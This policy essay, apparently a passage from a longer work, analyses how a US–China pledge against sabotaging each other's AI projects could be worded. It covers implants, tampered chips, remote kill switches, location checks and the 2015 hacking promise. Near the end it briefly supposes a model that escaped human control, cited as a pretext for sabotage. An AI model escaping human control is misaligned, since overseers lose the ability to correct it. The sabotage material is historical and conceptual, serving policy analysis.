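A program that an intruder leaves in a system is often called an implant, and it is dormant until it does something. Lawyers who think a violation of sovereignty requires damage or loss of function would not count a dormant implant as one, while France objects to any unauthorised entry. Some of the Tallinn Manual's experts took a middle position, that placing malicious software or a back door in a system could be enough, but they did not persuade the rest. China's position is unclear. Lin called American pre-positioning dangerous and urged both countries to follow international rules, but did not say which rule the pre-positioning broke.

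The disagreement is partly about whether an implant is more like stationed troops or like spying. Buchanan notes that stationing troops in another country without permission violates its sovereignty, even if the state sending them says they are there for defence. A lawyer could argue that an implant is similar, since a foreign state has deployed it on the victim's territory and can command it to act. Buchanan, however, classes defensive intrusions as intelligence work, which states have long tolerated. An implant built only to collect information fits that description well. One built only to destroy is more like the troops, although no foreign soldier has crossed the border.

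If a dormant implant is lawful, the targeted government has no right to take countermeasures, but it can plant its own implants without needing a justification. Under this permissive reading, neither government has a legal reason to stop planting them.

The Tallinn Manual's discussion of self-defence compares a logic bomb, a program that goes off automatically when certain conditions are met, to mines laid in a shipping lane. Inserting one may amount to an imminent armed attack if the conditions are likely to occur and the harm would be grave enough. But a state that installs malicious software that waits for a command may only be acquiring the ability to attack.

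A pledge could use this distinction even though most sabotage of an AI project would fall far short of an armed attack. Suppose a state leaves a program in a rival's cluster that will erase the model if training continues past day 60. Nobody has to give another order, so the state has already made its decision. A ban on activation should therefore treat setting an automatic trigger as activation. Otherwise, the state could claim until day 60 that it had kept its promise.

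### Preparing to break a promise

The case for covering access is that a pledge offers little protection if a government can break it within hours. Suppose a government needs 120 days to enter a developer's network and learn how to disrupt it. If it decides to break its promise on the first day of a 90-day training run, the run will end before it can do any damage by hacking. If it already had access, it could disrupt the run on any of the 90 days. These figures are invented, and better hacking tools would shorten the preparation, but Buchanan's point that targeted attacks take time suggests that a ban on access would meaningfully delay an attack. During that delay, the developer might discover the intruder, or the frightened government might calm down.

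The standard reply is that a state can prepare to break a promise without breaking it. China promised in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it has kept and enlarged its arsenal since. A no-first-use policy allows a state to own the weapons because it might need them to retaliate. A state could likewise justify hidden access to a rival's systems by saying it would use that access only if the rival sabotaged it first. The threat of retaliation might even help enforce the pledge, since nothing else would.

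A government that has promised only not to sabotage rival AI does not break that promise by keeping hidden access to a rival's systems. But the two governments could also promise not to prepare for sabotage, just as British law makes such preparation a separate offence, so the question is whether they should.

Here the nuclear comparison is less helpful to the defenders of access. China's missiles are in China, but a foothold is inside the rival's own machines, more like a bomb hidden in the other side's building. A state can parade its missiles and still have them afterward, but it cannot reveal a particular foothold without losing it. A general belief that China has access to American networks may deter Washington, as the Geneva remarks may have been meant to do. But a routine software update can remove any one foothold, so in a crisis its owner might be tempted to use it before it is gone.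 A state that feels sure its missiles will survive has much less reason to hurry.

The history of no-first-use pledges also shows that a state's preparations affect whether others believe its promise. The Soviet Union made such a pledge in 1982, and Western governments doubted it. After the Cold War, East German military records showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned for early use of nuclear weapons. Many analysts have found China's pledge more credible, partly because they think China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles for decades. A state could similarly make its non-sabotage pledge more believable by staying out of its rival's power and cooling controls and leaving no disruptive tools in its networks. It could still spy on the training cluster, and it could still break its promise, but doing so would often take longer.

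## Tampered hardware and remotely disabled chips

An outsider who wants a foothold in a rival's network usually has to break in once the machines are running. A state that can reach the hardware earlier may not need to, because the buyer will install the altered equipment itself. Officials and journalists often call any such alteration a backdoor, but they use the word for four different things:

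- a hidden flaw that makes a product work badly or fail
- a hidden channel for spying
- a disclosed check on where a chip is
- a disclosed function for remote disabling

Hidden flaws and hidden channels are supply-chain tampering. The disclosed functions are not, because a buyer can find out about them before paying. The three definitions of sabotage treat them as follows:

| | Destruction-only | Interference | Hindrance |
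|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw | Only if it destroys or permanently disables something | Probably, once the product is in use | Yes, if meant to slow the rival's AI |
| Hidden spying channel | No | No, unless it also impairs the product | Usually no |
| Disclosed location check | No | No | Only if meant to slow the rival's AI |
| Disclosed remote disabling | Only if someone uses it and the effect is permanent | Only if someone uses it without the operator's consent | Yes, if meant to slow the rival's AI |

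A spying channel can stop a product from doing its job. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and rigged many of the machines so that the agencies could read the messages. Those machines failed because their purpose was to keep messages secret, whereas an AI chip with a similar channel could still train models perfectly well.

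The table marks hidden flaws as "probably" for two reasons. The chip does not yet belong to the rival when someone alters it in the factory. It has also never worked properly, so a lawyer could deny that anyone had impaired it.

### Farewell

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began handing over thousands of documents about Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology. Western governments restricted sales of much of this technology to the Soviet bloc, so the KGB used theft, bribery and front companies to get it. The documents showed what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted, and France shared them with the United States.

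Gus Weiss, who worked for Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, suggested supplying the Soviets with items on the list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. In a 1996 article for the CIA's journal, Weiss described flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, doctored chips in military equipment, and defective plans that disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss had reason to be proud of the scheme, and outsiders can do little to check how much damage it did.

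The best-known story about Farewell is also the most doubtful. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the CIA had planted malicious code in pipeline software that the KGB stole from a Canadian company, and that the code caused an enormous explosion in Siberia in 1982. Weiss's article mentions no explosion. A retired KGB officer who had served in the region recalled only a smaller accident that year, which he blamed on poor construction. No independent evidence for Reed's version seems to have emerged, so it is a poor precedent.

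Even leaving aside the explosion, the operation shows how enforcing export controls can turn into sabotage. When Western governments only refused to sell turbines, Soviet factory managers knew they lacked one and could look elsewhere, but managers who received a faulty turbine made plans that relied on it because they didn't know about the fault.

The same difference would matter in AI. If a seller withholds 30,000 of the 100,000 chips for the hypothetical 90-day training run, the run takes about 129 days. If the seller instead supplies 30,000 chips that corrupt the calculations without warning, and the developer discovers this on day 60, it will have paid for the bad chips and may have to discard the model and start again with the 70,000 good ones. The training would then finish on about day 189.

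A buyer's wrongdoing does not justify every response to it. American courts have held a householder liable for injuring a burglar with a spring gun, and workers at a Soviet chemical plant had not stolen anything. A defender of Farewell could still fairly answer Soviet complaints of dishonesty by saying that only people who broke the rules received faulty goods.

Weiss also expected the operation to succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. If China made a similar discovery today, it would probably also distrust goods that its companies had bought openly.

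### The pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded within minutes of each other. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed more than 30 people, including children, and wounded thousands. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the operation. Israeli agents had reportedly hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through front companies under a Taiwanese brand.

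The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the pager attack broke the laws of war, partly because the attackers could not know who was holding each device. Defenders replied that the attack was unusually well aimed because Hezbollah had issued the pagers to its own members. Lawyers also disagree about how to apply a treaty protocol that binds Israel and bans booby-traps made to look like harmless portable objects.

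A pledge about AI would not have to settle that dispute, but the operation shows why its wording matters. The agents apparently controlled the pagers when they altered them, and the pagers then worked normally for months. A pledge that protected only equipment already in the rival's hands might cover the explosions but not the alteration. Drafters could fix this by forbidding each state to secretly alter goods intended for the other's AI projects so that the goods fail or work worse. That clause would apply from the day of the alteration, and it would also cover Farewell's turbines if they had been AI chips.

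### Two norms against tampering

Governments have already agreed on some language about tampering. Under norm 13(i) of the 2015 UN report, states should take "reasonable steps" to protect the integrity of the supply chain. They should also "seek to prevent" the spread of malicious tools and the use of "harmful hidden functions".

Like the norm on critical infrastructure, this one is voluntary. It is also weakly worded, since a government can seek to prevent tampering by companies and criminals without expressly promising not to tamper itself. The words "harmful" and "hidden" narrow the norm further. A published off-switch is not hidden, and a government could argue that a concealed tracker is not harmful. The UN experts' 2021 report goes a little further than the norm by suggesting that states prohibit the introduction of harmful hidden functions.

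The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other experts launched in 2017 with Dutch government support, proposed a more direct rule. It said that neither states nor anyone else should tamper with products and services "in development and production", or let others do so, if this may "substantially impair the stability of cyberspace".

The last phrase limits the rule considerably. The commission explained that the rule would not forbid intercepting and altering a few devices for military espionage or a criminal investigation. An agency that weakened 30,000 chips bound for one Chinese developer might argue that cyberspace as a whole was as stable as before. If it intercepted finished chips on their way to the airport, it could also argue that production was already over. A flaw in the chip's design would be harder to defend because it would reach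 every customer.

A non-sabotage pledge could drop both limits, because it would protect particular projects rather than cyberspace in general. China has little reason to object in principle, because its 2020 data security initiative asked companies not to install backdoors in their products.

### China's summons of Nvidia

In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. The administration allowed sales again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, according to Tang (2025) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

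In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator gave two reasons for concern. American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and unnamed American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither shows that the H20 contained such technology, and the regulator does not appear to have published any proof since.

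The suspicion had some basis. A week earlier, the White House had published an AI plan that recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of certain countries, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask which features already existed. Geopolitechs also notes that China's security ministry had warned on 21 July about foreign chips with deliberate backdoors.

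Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a chip with a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The device had a built-in way for officials to read messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia did not object to optional software that customers control.

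The summons had an effect even though it is not a penalty under Chinese law. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August, Beijing had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only motive. Still, the episode shows that a seller can lose customers over a function that is only under discussion.

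### Trackers and location checks

The day after that report, Reuters wrote that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. The story, which Maritime Professional ran as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), cited two people with direct knowledge. They said officials tracked only shipments under investigation that seemed likely to end up in China. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one case from 2024 some were inside the servers. The manufacturer did not always know about them. American investigators have used such devices since at least 1985, and smugglers of AI chips now search for them.

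A tracker of this kind is a hidden channel, but it only reports a crate's location and does not interfere with the chips, so it would not count as sabotage under a pledge that permitted espionage. However, a Chinese engineer who found one inside a server and could not tell what else it did might suspect sabotage.

Location checks do the same job openly. In one common method, a trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 3 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. The smugglers could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but they could not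 make it seem closer unless they extracted the key.

In practice, location checks are less precise because signals take indirect routes and equipment adds delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait.

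Nvidia introduced location-tracking software for its AI chips in December 2025, after its dispute with the Chinese regulator. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that customers could choose whether to use it, and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* reported that it had no kill switch. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. It has not said when the requirement will start. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. The software will no longer be optional for these neoclouds, as Nvidia described it in 2025, but it is still disclosed to them.

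Nvidia was under pressure by then. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Congress may make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in their annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

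A version of the Chip Security Act published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require location verification on advanced chips before export. According to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the bill would also require chipmakers to report suspected diversion and the department to study additional methods. Location verification alone would not let anyone switch off a chip, but the study might lead to proposals that would.

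The industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the new functions could expose the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers that timing checks need not enable government surveillance and would let the United States export more chips safely. Both could be right about a simple timing check, which reveals little but adds code that can be attacked. The security concern is much more serious for a function that can stop the chip.

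### Chips that stop working outside authorised places

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that firmware, the basic software built into a chip, should check the chip's location and disable it outside authorised places. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium and want to keep the chips mainly from terrorists and small pariah states. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under licence and reroutes them to China.

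They describe remotely disabling chips as nonproliferation, but their escalation ladder lists cyberattacks that make chips fail more often under covert sabotage. A Chinese developer might have trouble seeing the difference if its chips stopped either way. They could answer that the disabling function is disclosed and the cyberattack is secret. That is a real difference, but it doesn't address who owns the chips.

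In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests a stricter design for a different purpose, which is to preserve governments' ability to restrain dangerous AI. New chips would have to prove their location to run at all, and nobody could turn the check off. This would be harder to evade than an off-switch that waits for a signal, because a smuggler could block the signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

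If each proof depended on a reply from an American server, however, the United States could disable chips anywhere by not replying. A pledge that forbade only shutdown commands would not cover this. The pledge should also treat withholding a routine authorisation as disabling the chip, just as abandoning a maintenance contract on a government's orders can amount to interference.

### A smuggled chip in a rival's data centre

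Suppose a Malaysian company buys 30,000 chips with a disclosed off-switch and sells them to smugglers, who deliver them to a Chinese developer. The developer adds them to 70,000 chips of its own and starts the 90-day run. On day 45 the US government discovers where the smuggled chips are and has them switched off. Half the work remains, and the developer's own 70,000 chips need about 64 days to do it, so the run finishes on day 109, 19 days late.

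Ownership is a weaker argument for Washington than it may seem. When Russian soldiers took nearly $5 million worth of farm vehicles from a dealer in occupied Melitopol in 2022, someone locked the machines remotely after they reached Chechnya, CNN reported. Those vehicles still belonged to the dealer, whereas Nvidia has sold the smuggled chips and kept the money. American law allows the government to confiscate illegally exported goods, but an American court cannot send officers to seize them in Shanghai. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. A Chinese lawyer could argue that sending a shutdown signal to chips in China breaks that rule.

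Disclosure is a better argument for Washington. A developer that buys chips on the black market, knowing that they have an off-switch, has taken an avoidable risk. If the chips stop working, it also knows why at once and need not suspect an unknown attacker. But to count as disclosure, the published terms would have to state who can switch off the chips and on what grounds. A general warning about export rules would not be enough.

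On a literal reading, however, the shutdown is sabotage, because the interference definition requires the consent of whoever operates the system. The Malaysian company may have accepted the off-switch when it bought the chips, but the Chinese developer operating them did not agree to anything. On the same reading, the dealer's lock would have needed the consent of the soldiers in Chechnya. Drafters could instead require the consent of the lawful operator, but the two governments might disagree about which law applies, because a chip that left Malaysia in breach of American export rules may be the developer's lawful property in China.

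The shutdown on day 45 still leaves the developer 20 days ahead of where it would be if customs officers had seized the chips before they reached China. In that case, it would have started with 70,000 chips and finished on day 129. A sudden loss of chips might crash the run and destroy some work, but the developer would probably still be no worse off than if the export controls had succeeded. The shutdown is more serious if it disrupts work that the developer does for other people, such as running a hospital's software. An error in the location check could also stop chips in a lawful data centre.

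A pledge could treat a smuggled chip that never starts in China differently from one that is shut down there in the middle of a run. If a publicly disclosed lock disables the chip on arrival, the smuggler's customer is in much the same position as if the seller had refused to supply it, because nobody has built anything on the chip yet. Switching off a chip that is already part of a working cluster has most of the features of interference, even though the developer should not have had the chip. Drafters who used the interference definition could therefore exempt disclosed locks that work on arrival and forbid later shutdowns. The US government would lose some ability to punish smuggling, but it could still prosecute the smugglers.

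The other definitions give odder results. A destruction-only pledge would permit the shutdown if Washington could reverse it, but would forbid a lock that permanently ruined the chip, even if the lock triggered on the day the chip arrived. Under the hindrance definition, the answer would depend on whether Washington wanted to uphold its licensing rules or slow Chinese AI, and it might well want both.

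### A lawfully sold chip in a crisis

Now suppose that the developer bought the 30,000 chips under an American licence, and Washington switches them off on day 45, when a crisis over Taiwan begins. The run again finishes 19 days late, but the customs officers' seizure is no longer a fair comparison, because the developer did nothing wrong. Without the shutdown, it could have used chips that both governments had allowed it to buy. The shutdown is sabotage under the interference definition unless the developer consented, and under the hindrance definition if Washington meant to slow the developer's AI.

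It would be safer for the pledge to count a buyer's consent only for specified purposes, such as disabling a stolen chip, and never for a government's order in a political dispute. Otherwise, Washington might argue that the buyer authorised a shutdown by accepting a contract that disclosed the off-switch, and a literal reading of the pledge could support that. But if every leading chip came with the same term, buyers could refuse it only by going without those chips. Accepting such consent would therefore let sellers exempt themselves from the pledge through their own contracts.

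Governments sometimes block the use of property that foreigners own. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, which were mostly in accounts under their own jurisdiction. Remotely disabling chips in Shanghai would be different, because it would affect machines on Chinese soil, whereas an official who orders a bank in New York not to make a payment is acting on American soil. Cutting off chips that a Chinese company was renting in an American data centre would be much closer to the freeze on Russia's reserves.

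An off-switch in legally exported chips would also worry Beijing before anyone used it. The American president could use it to delay many Chinese developers at once, and they could not remove it the way they might remove an intruder from their networks. They could prepare by keeping spare Chinese chips or by avoiding American chips, as Beijing urged them to do with the H20. In a crisis, a developer might disconnect its chips from the internet to block a shutdown signal, so Washington might rush to send the signal first.

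Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches" as one way to make MAIM more stable. If a shutdown needed keys from both governments, it would be an agreed restraint, and neither government could use the switch alone to sabotage the other. That might suit chips that both governments had agreed to monitor, but it would do little against smuggling, because Beijing could protect a smuggled chip by withholding its key.

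## What a narrow definition permits and a broad one costs

A pledge that banned only destruction would let Washington switch off lawfully sold chips in a crisis if it could switch them on again, while a pledge that banned hindrance could forbid it to refuse the sale. A narrow pledge is easy to sign because it prohibits so little. A broad one sounds more reassuring but would be much harder to sign and to keep. The United States and China have already made a narrow promise not to steal trade secrets, and its record is the best available evidence of how such promises work.

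### The 2015 promise about commercial hacking

In September 2015, at the end of Xi Jinping's first state visit to the United States, President Barack Obama announced an understanding with China about hacking. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (The White House, *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States*, 2015).

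These words exclude a great deal. An employee who carries secrets out on paper has not committed cyber-enabled theft. A government that ignores private hackers may not be knowingly supporting them. A spy agency can still steal the design of a jet engine for its air force, because the promise covers only theft meant to help companies. The US government gave up nothing by its own account, since Obama said in the same announcement that it "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain". The promise left it free to keep spying for national security.

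The promise was not legally binding, but the two governments backed it with a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that was supposed to meet twice a year. G20 leaders adopted nearly the same wording two months later (Morrison 2019, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, a memo for the US Senate).

Before May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the security company FireEye saw about 60 attacks a month from China aimed at intellectual property. The number fell below 40 after the charges and below 10 after the United States threatened sanctions in 2015, according to Axios' *China broke hacking pact before new tariff fight* (2018).

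The timing suggests that the promise did not start the decline. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 hacking groups that the company believed worked from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly to avoid embarrassing him. Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the promise. FireEye saw only part of the activity, mostly on its customers' networks, but it sold protection against hackers and so had little reason to exaggerate the decline.

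Several things could explain the fall besides the promise. Xi was centralising the army's hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Axios that China was physically moving its hackers at the time, and that Xi's real fear was sanctions on the companies that profited from the theft. *Attribution by Indictment*, a legal article, cites a *Washington Post* report from November 2015 that China had shifted commercial hacking from its army to a civilian agency. In *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), the law professor Jack Goldsmith and the China scholar Robert Williams attribute the apparent slowdown to Xi's reforms and to better concealment. If they are right about concealment, part of the fall was only in what outsiders could detect.

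A CrowdStrike vice-president told reporters that the hackers "started coming back" by 2017 and were "back in full force" throughout 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2019). We would expect this recovery if a reorganisation had interrupted their work, but worsening relations between the two countries could also explain it.

American officials took some time to call this a breach. The two governments reaffirmed the promise in October 2017, The Strategist notes. In November 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative reported in *Update Concerning China’s Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* that Chinese theft by hacking had become more frequent and more sophisticated that year. The report also quotes Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, saying that China's commitment "has not been kept". In December, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein announced charges against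 two hackers accused of working with China's Ministry of State Security, and said that the alleged activity "violates the commitment" (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain's foreign secretary said that the activity also went against promises China had made to the United Kingdom and the G20, SecurityWeek reported.

USTR was defending tariffs on China, so it had a reason to stress the breaches. Morrison notes that the US has no public official statistics on the thefts, and quotes a US intelligence official who said in August 2018 that Chinese activity was still at "volumes significantly lower" than before the promise. Both accounts could be accurate if hacking was rising from a low level. The promise may therefore have deepened or prolonged a decline that other pressures had begun.

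China faced few consequences for breaking its earlier pledge, if it did break it. Goldsmith and Williams cite a report that the Trump administration considered adding financial sanctions to the December charges, and that the treasury secretary blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks. A non-sabotage pledge would also depend on reputation, and governments would again have other dealings with each other that they did not want to disrupt.

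### Ways around a narrow text

A government can get around a narrow promise by switching to means that the text permits. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Germany released chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, which was technically allowed. The 2015 promise left a similar gap by covering only hacking. USTR describes how Chinese intelligence officers also recruited employees of aircraft companies to take secrets, although nothing shows that the promise caused them to do this. Under a pledge that banned only destruction, a government could still hold back its rival by slowing a training cluster.

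A state could also evade a narrow definition by relabelling what it does. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology as a condition of investing. It revised its laws to "encourage" such transfers without requiring them, and American companies worried that officials would treat the encouragement as a requirement. Morrison counts at least eight more Chinese commitments on the subject between 2010 and 2016, and the United States was still making the same complaint in 2018. The word "permanent" in the destruction-only definition leaves room for similar relabelling. A state that encrypted a developer's models and kept the key could say that it had deleted nothing and might restore them any day.

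A proxy makes it harder to show that a government was involved. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking three businesses. Some of the alleged conduct took place after the 2015 promise. Goldsmith and Williams (2017) report in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail “Norm” Against Commercial Espionage* that Boyusec was nominally private but that analysts had linked it to the Ministry of State Security. To prove a breach, Washington would have had to show that the Chinese government knew of and supported the thefts. FireEye doubted that the state directed all of the 72 groups it studied to the same degree, since they included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

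Finally, a government can claim an exempt purpose. FireEye often found hackers taking data with both military and commercial uses, such as navigation technology, and said it was hard to tell which use they intended without knowing who ended up using the data. In the Boyusec case, the prosecutors took care to state that the stolen satellite-navigation technology had no military use. Less than three months before the promise, China had also adopted a law that treats economic security as part of national security. Goldsmith and Williams conclude that almost any economic aim could count as a security aim by that definition, and doubt that the two governments ever agreed on what the exemption meant.

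An AI pledge with an exception for safety would have the same weakness. A state that ruined a rival's training run could say it was stopping a model that might have escaped human control, a reason for sabotage that MAIM's proponents accept. Broadening the list of forbidden acts would make it harder for states to switch to a method the pledge doesn't forbid, but it would do little to stop them from using proxies or pretexts.

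### How much delay a destruction-only pledge would remove

How much these gaps matter depends on which acts would cause most of the delay. In the following invented example, a government estimates how likely its rival is to use each kind of act over the next few years, and how long each would delay the government's leading AI project. Multiplying the two gives the expected delay from each.

| Act | Chance | Delay if it happens | Expected delay |
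|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive attack | 5% | 12 months | 0.6 months |
| Covert interference | 30% | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| Tampered hardware | 20% | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| Input denial | 90% | 6 months | 5.4 months |
| Total | | | 7.8 months |

If the rival kept a destruction-only pledge perfectly, the expected delay of 7.8 months would fall by 0.6 months, or about 8%. An interference pledge, which also covers tampering, would reduce it by 2.4 months, or about 31%. The other 5.4 months come from input denial, which only a hindrance pledge would affect. The example assumes that the delays add up and that the tampered hardware causes no permanent damage. In reality the delays would overlap, because a developer that was already short of chips would lose less if someone bombed its half-empty building.

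Even the 8% assumes that the rival would not turn to covert interference instead. If giving up bombing raised the chance of covert interference from 30% to 45%, the expected delay from it would rise from 1.2 months to 1.8, cancelling the whole benefit of the pledge. Nobody knows how readily governments would switch. Covert interference requires access that may take months to prepare, but a government that had prepared both options could switch at once.

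### If the aim is to prevent war

A pledge that covers only destruction would therefore prevent almost no delay. But its supporters could reply that the pledge is meant to keep the two countries from fighting, not to prevent delay. Patell and Guest defend restraint on this ground, arguing that a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it was likely to win, so reassuring a rival serves American interests. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win.

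The same example gives a very different result if we measure the risk of war. Suppose a destructive attack would lead to war half the time, covert interference or tampered hardware 2% of the time, and input denial 0.5% of the time. If we multiply these rates by the chances in the table, destructive attack contributes 2.5 percentage points to the risk of war, covert interference 0.6, tampered hardware 0.4 and input denial 0.45. A destruction-only pledge would remove 2.5 of the 3.95 points, or about 63%. Switching also matters much less, since raising the chance of covert interference to 45% would add back only 0.3 points.

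These figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on the first one. If only one destructive attack in ten led to war, the pledge would remove about 26% of the risk. Covert acts may be more dangerous than they look, because a government that cannot explain a failed training run may blame its rival and retaliate. Economic pressure can also contribute to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later. China has more ways to cope with a shortage of chips than Japan had with a shortage of oil, but the 0.5% estimate could still be too low.

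The UN Charter already forbids such attacks in peacetime, but a government that had also publicly renounced them would find it harder to plead self-defence later, provided the pledge said it still applied when a rival was pulling ahead.

A narrow pledge may have an advantage over a broad one in a crisis, because a frightened government could still hack, spy and withhold chips before considering missiles. Under a broad pledge, every hostile act would break the same promise, so a government that had already broken it in a small way might see less reason to avoid more serious attacks.

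How useful a pledge covering only destruction would be therefore depends on what a government wants from it. It would do almost nothing for a Chinese official who wanted Blackwell chips and little for an American developer worried about corrupted training data, but it could be very useful to anyone whose main fear was an airstrike.

### Why a hindrance pledge would fail

Washington and Beijing would both face accusations of breaking a hindrance pledge on the day they signed it, Washington over its chip controls and Beijing over its licences on chip metals. The drafters could exempt existing rules, but governments keep changing them. An exemption agreed in early 2026 would not have covered the rule that Washington introduced that November.

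The pledge would also lead to regular accusations. Officials in both countries constantly make decisions about licences, visas and investments, and the other side could suspect a hostile motive in any of them. If each government made 1,000 such decisions a year that affected the other's AI industry, and the other complained about 1% of them, there would be 20 complaints a year, nearly all about trade and migration. A complaint about a sabotaged training run would then be easy to dismiss as another of the same kind.

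Officials already use the word "sabotage" loosely. In 2014, American prosecutors charged the five Chinese officers in a case about stolen trade secrets. Attorney General Eric Holder said, in a statement that FireEye reproduces, that Washington would not tolerate a nation that "seeks to illegally sabotage American companies".

The most serious fault of the hindrance definition is that it makes refusing a licence and bombing a data centre violations of the same pledge. Governments tend to answer one violation with another. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did so too. Even an accident can prompt retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon abandoned the restraint they had shown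 about bombing cities.

If the pledge also covered export controls, a government that wanted to hack a rival's cluster could cite the rival's latest export control and claim that the pledge was no longer binding. Under the law of treaties, only a serious breach entitles the other party to suspend a treaty. A political pledge has no such threshold unless the drafters include one.

Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans on a weapon have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow some uses. This is weaker support for the hindrance definition, despite its simplicity, because breaches would be harder to recognise than a gas attack, which soldiers can usually identify. Nobody can tell whether an official who refused a licence meant to slow Chinese AI or to keep chips from the Chinese army.

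Rules about purpose can work when the purpose is visible in the object. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and an engineer can examine a laser to see what it was built to do. Such a rule is harder to apply to a refused licence, which looks the same whatever the official's motive was.

A hindrance pledge would also be unlikely to win support in Washington. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat on any agreement and want the United States to deny it AI capability as broadly as possible. A hindrance pledge would forbid this denial, which they think is the only policy that can work.

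People who favour talks are also wary of bargaining over chips. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for looser export controls, because a half-hearted concession would not make AI safer. This objection is weaker for a non-sabotage pledge, because a government can keep a promise not to attack something even if it made that promise reluctantly, in exchange for something else.

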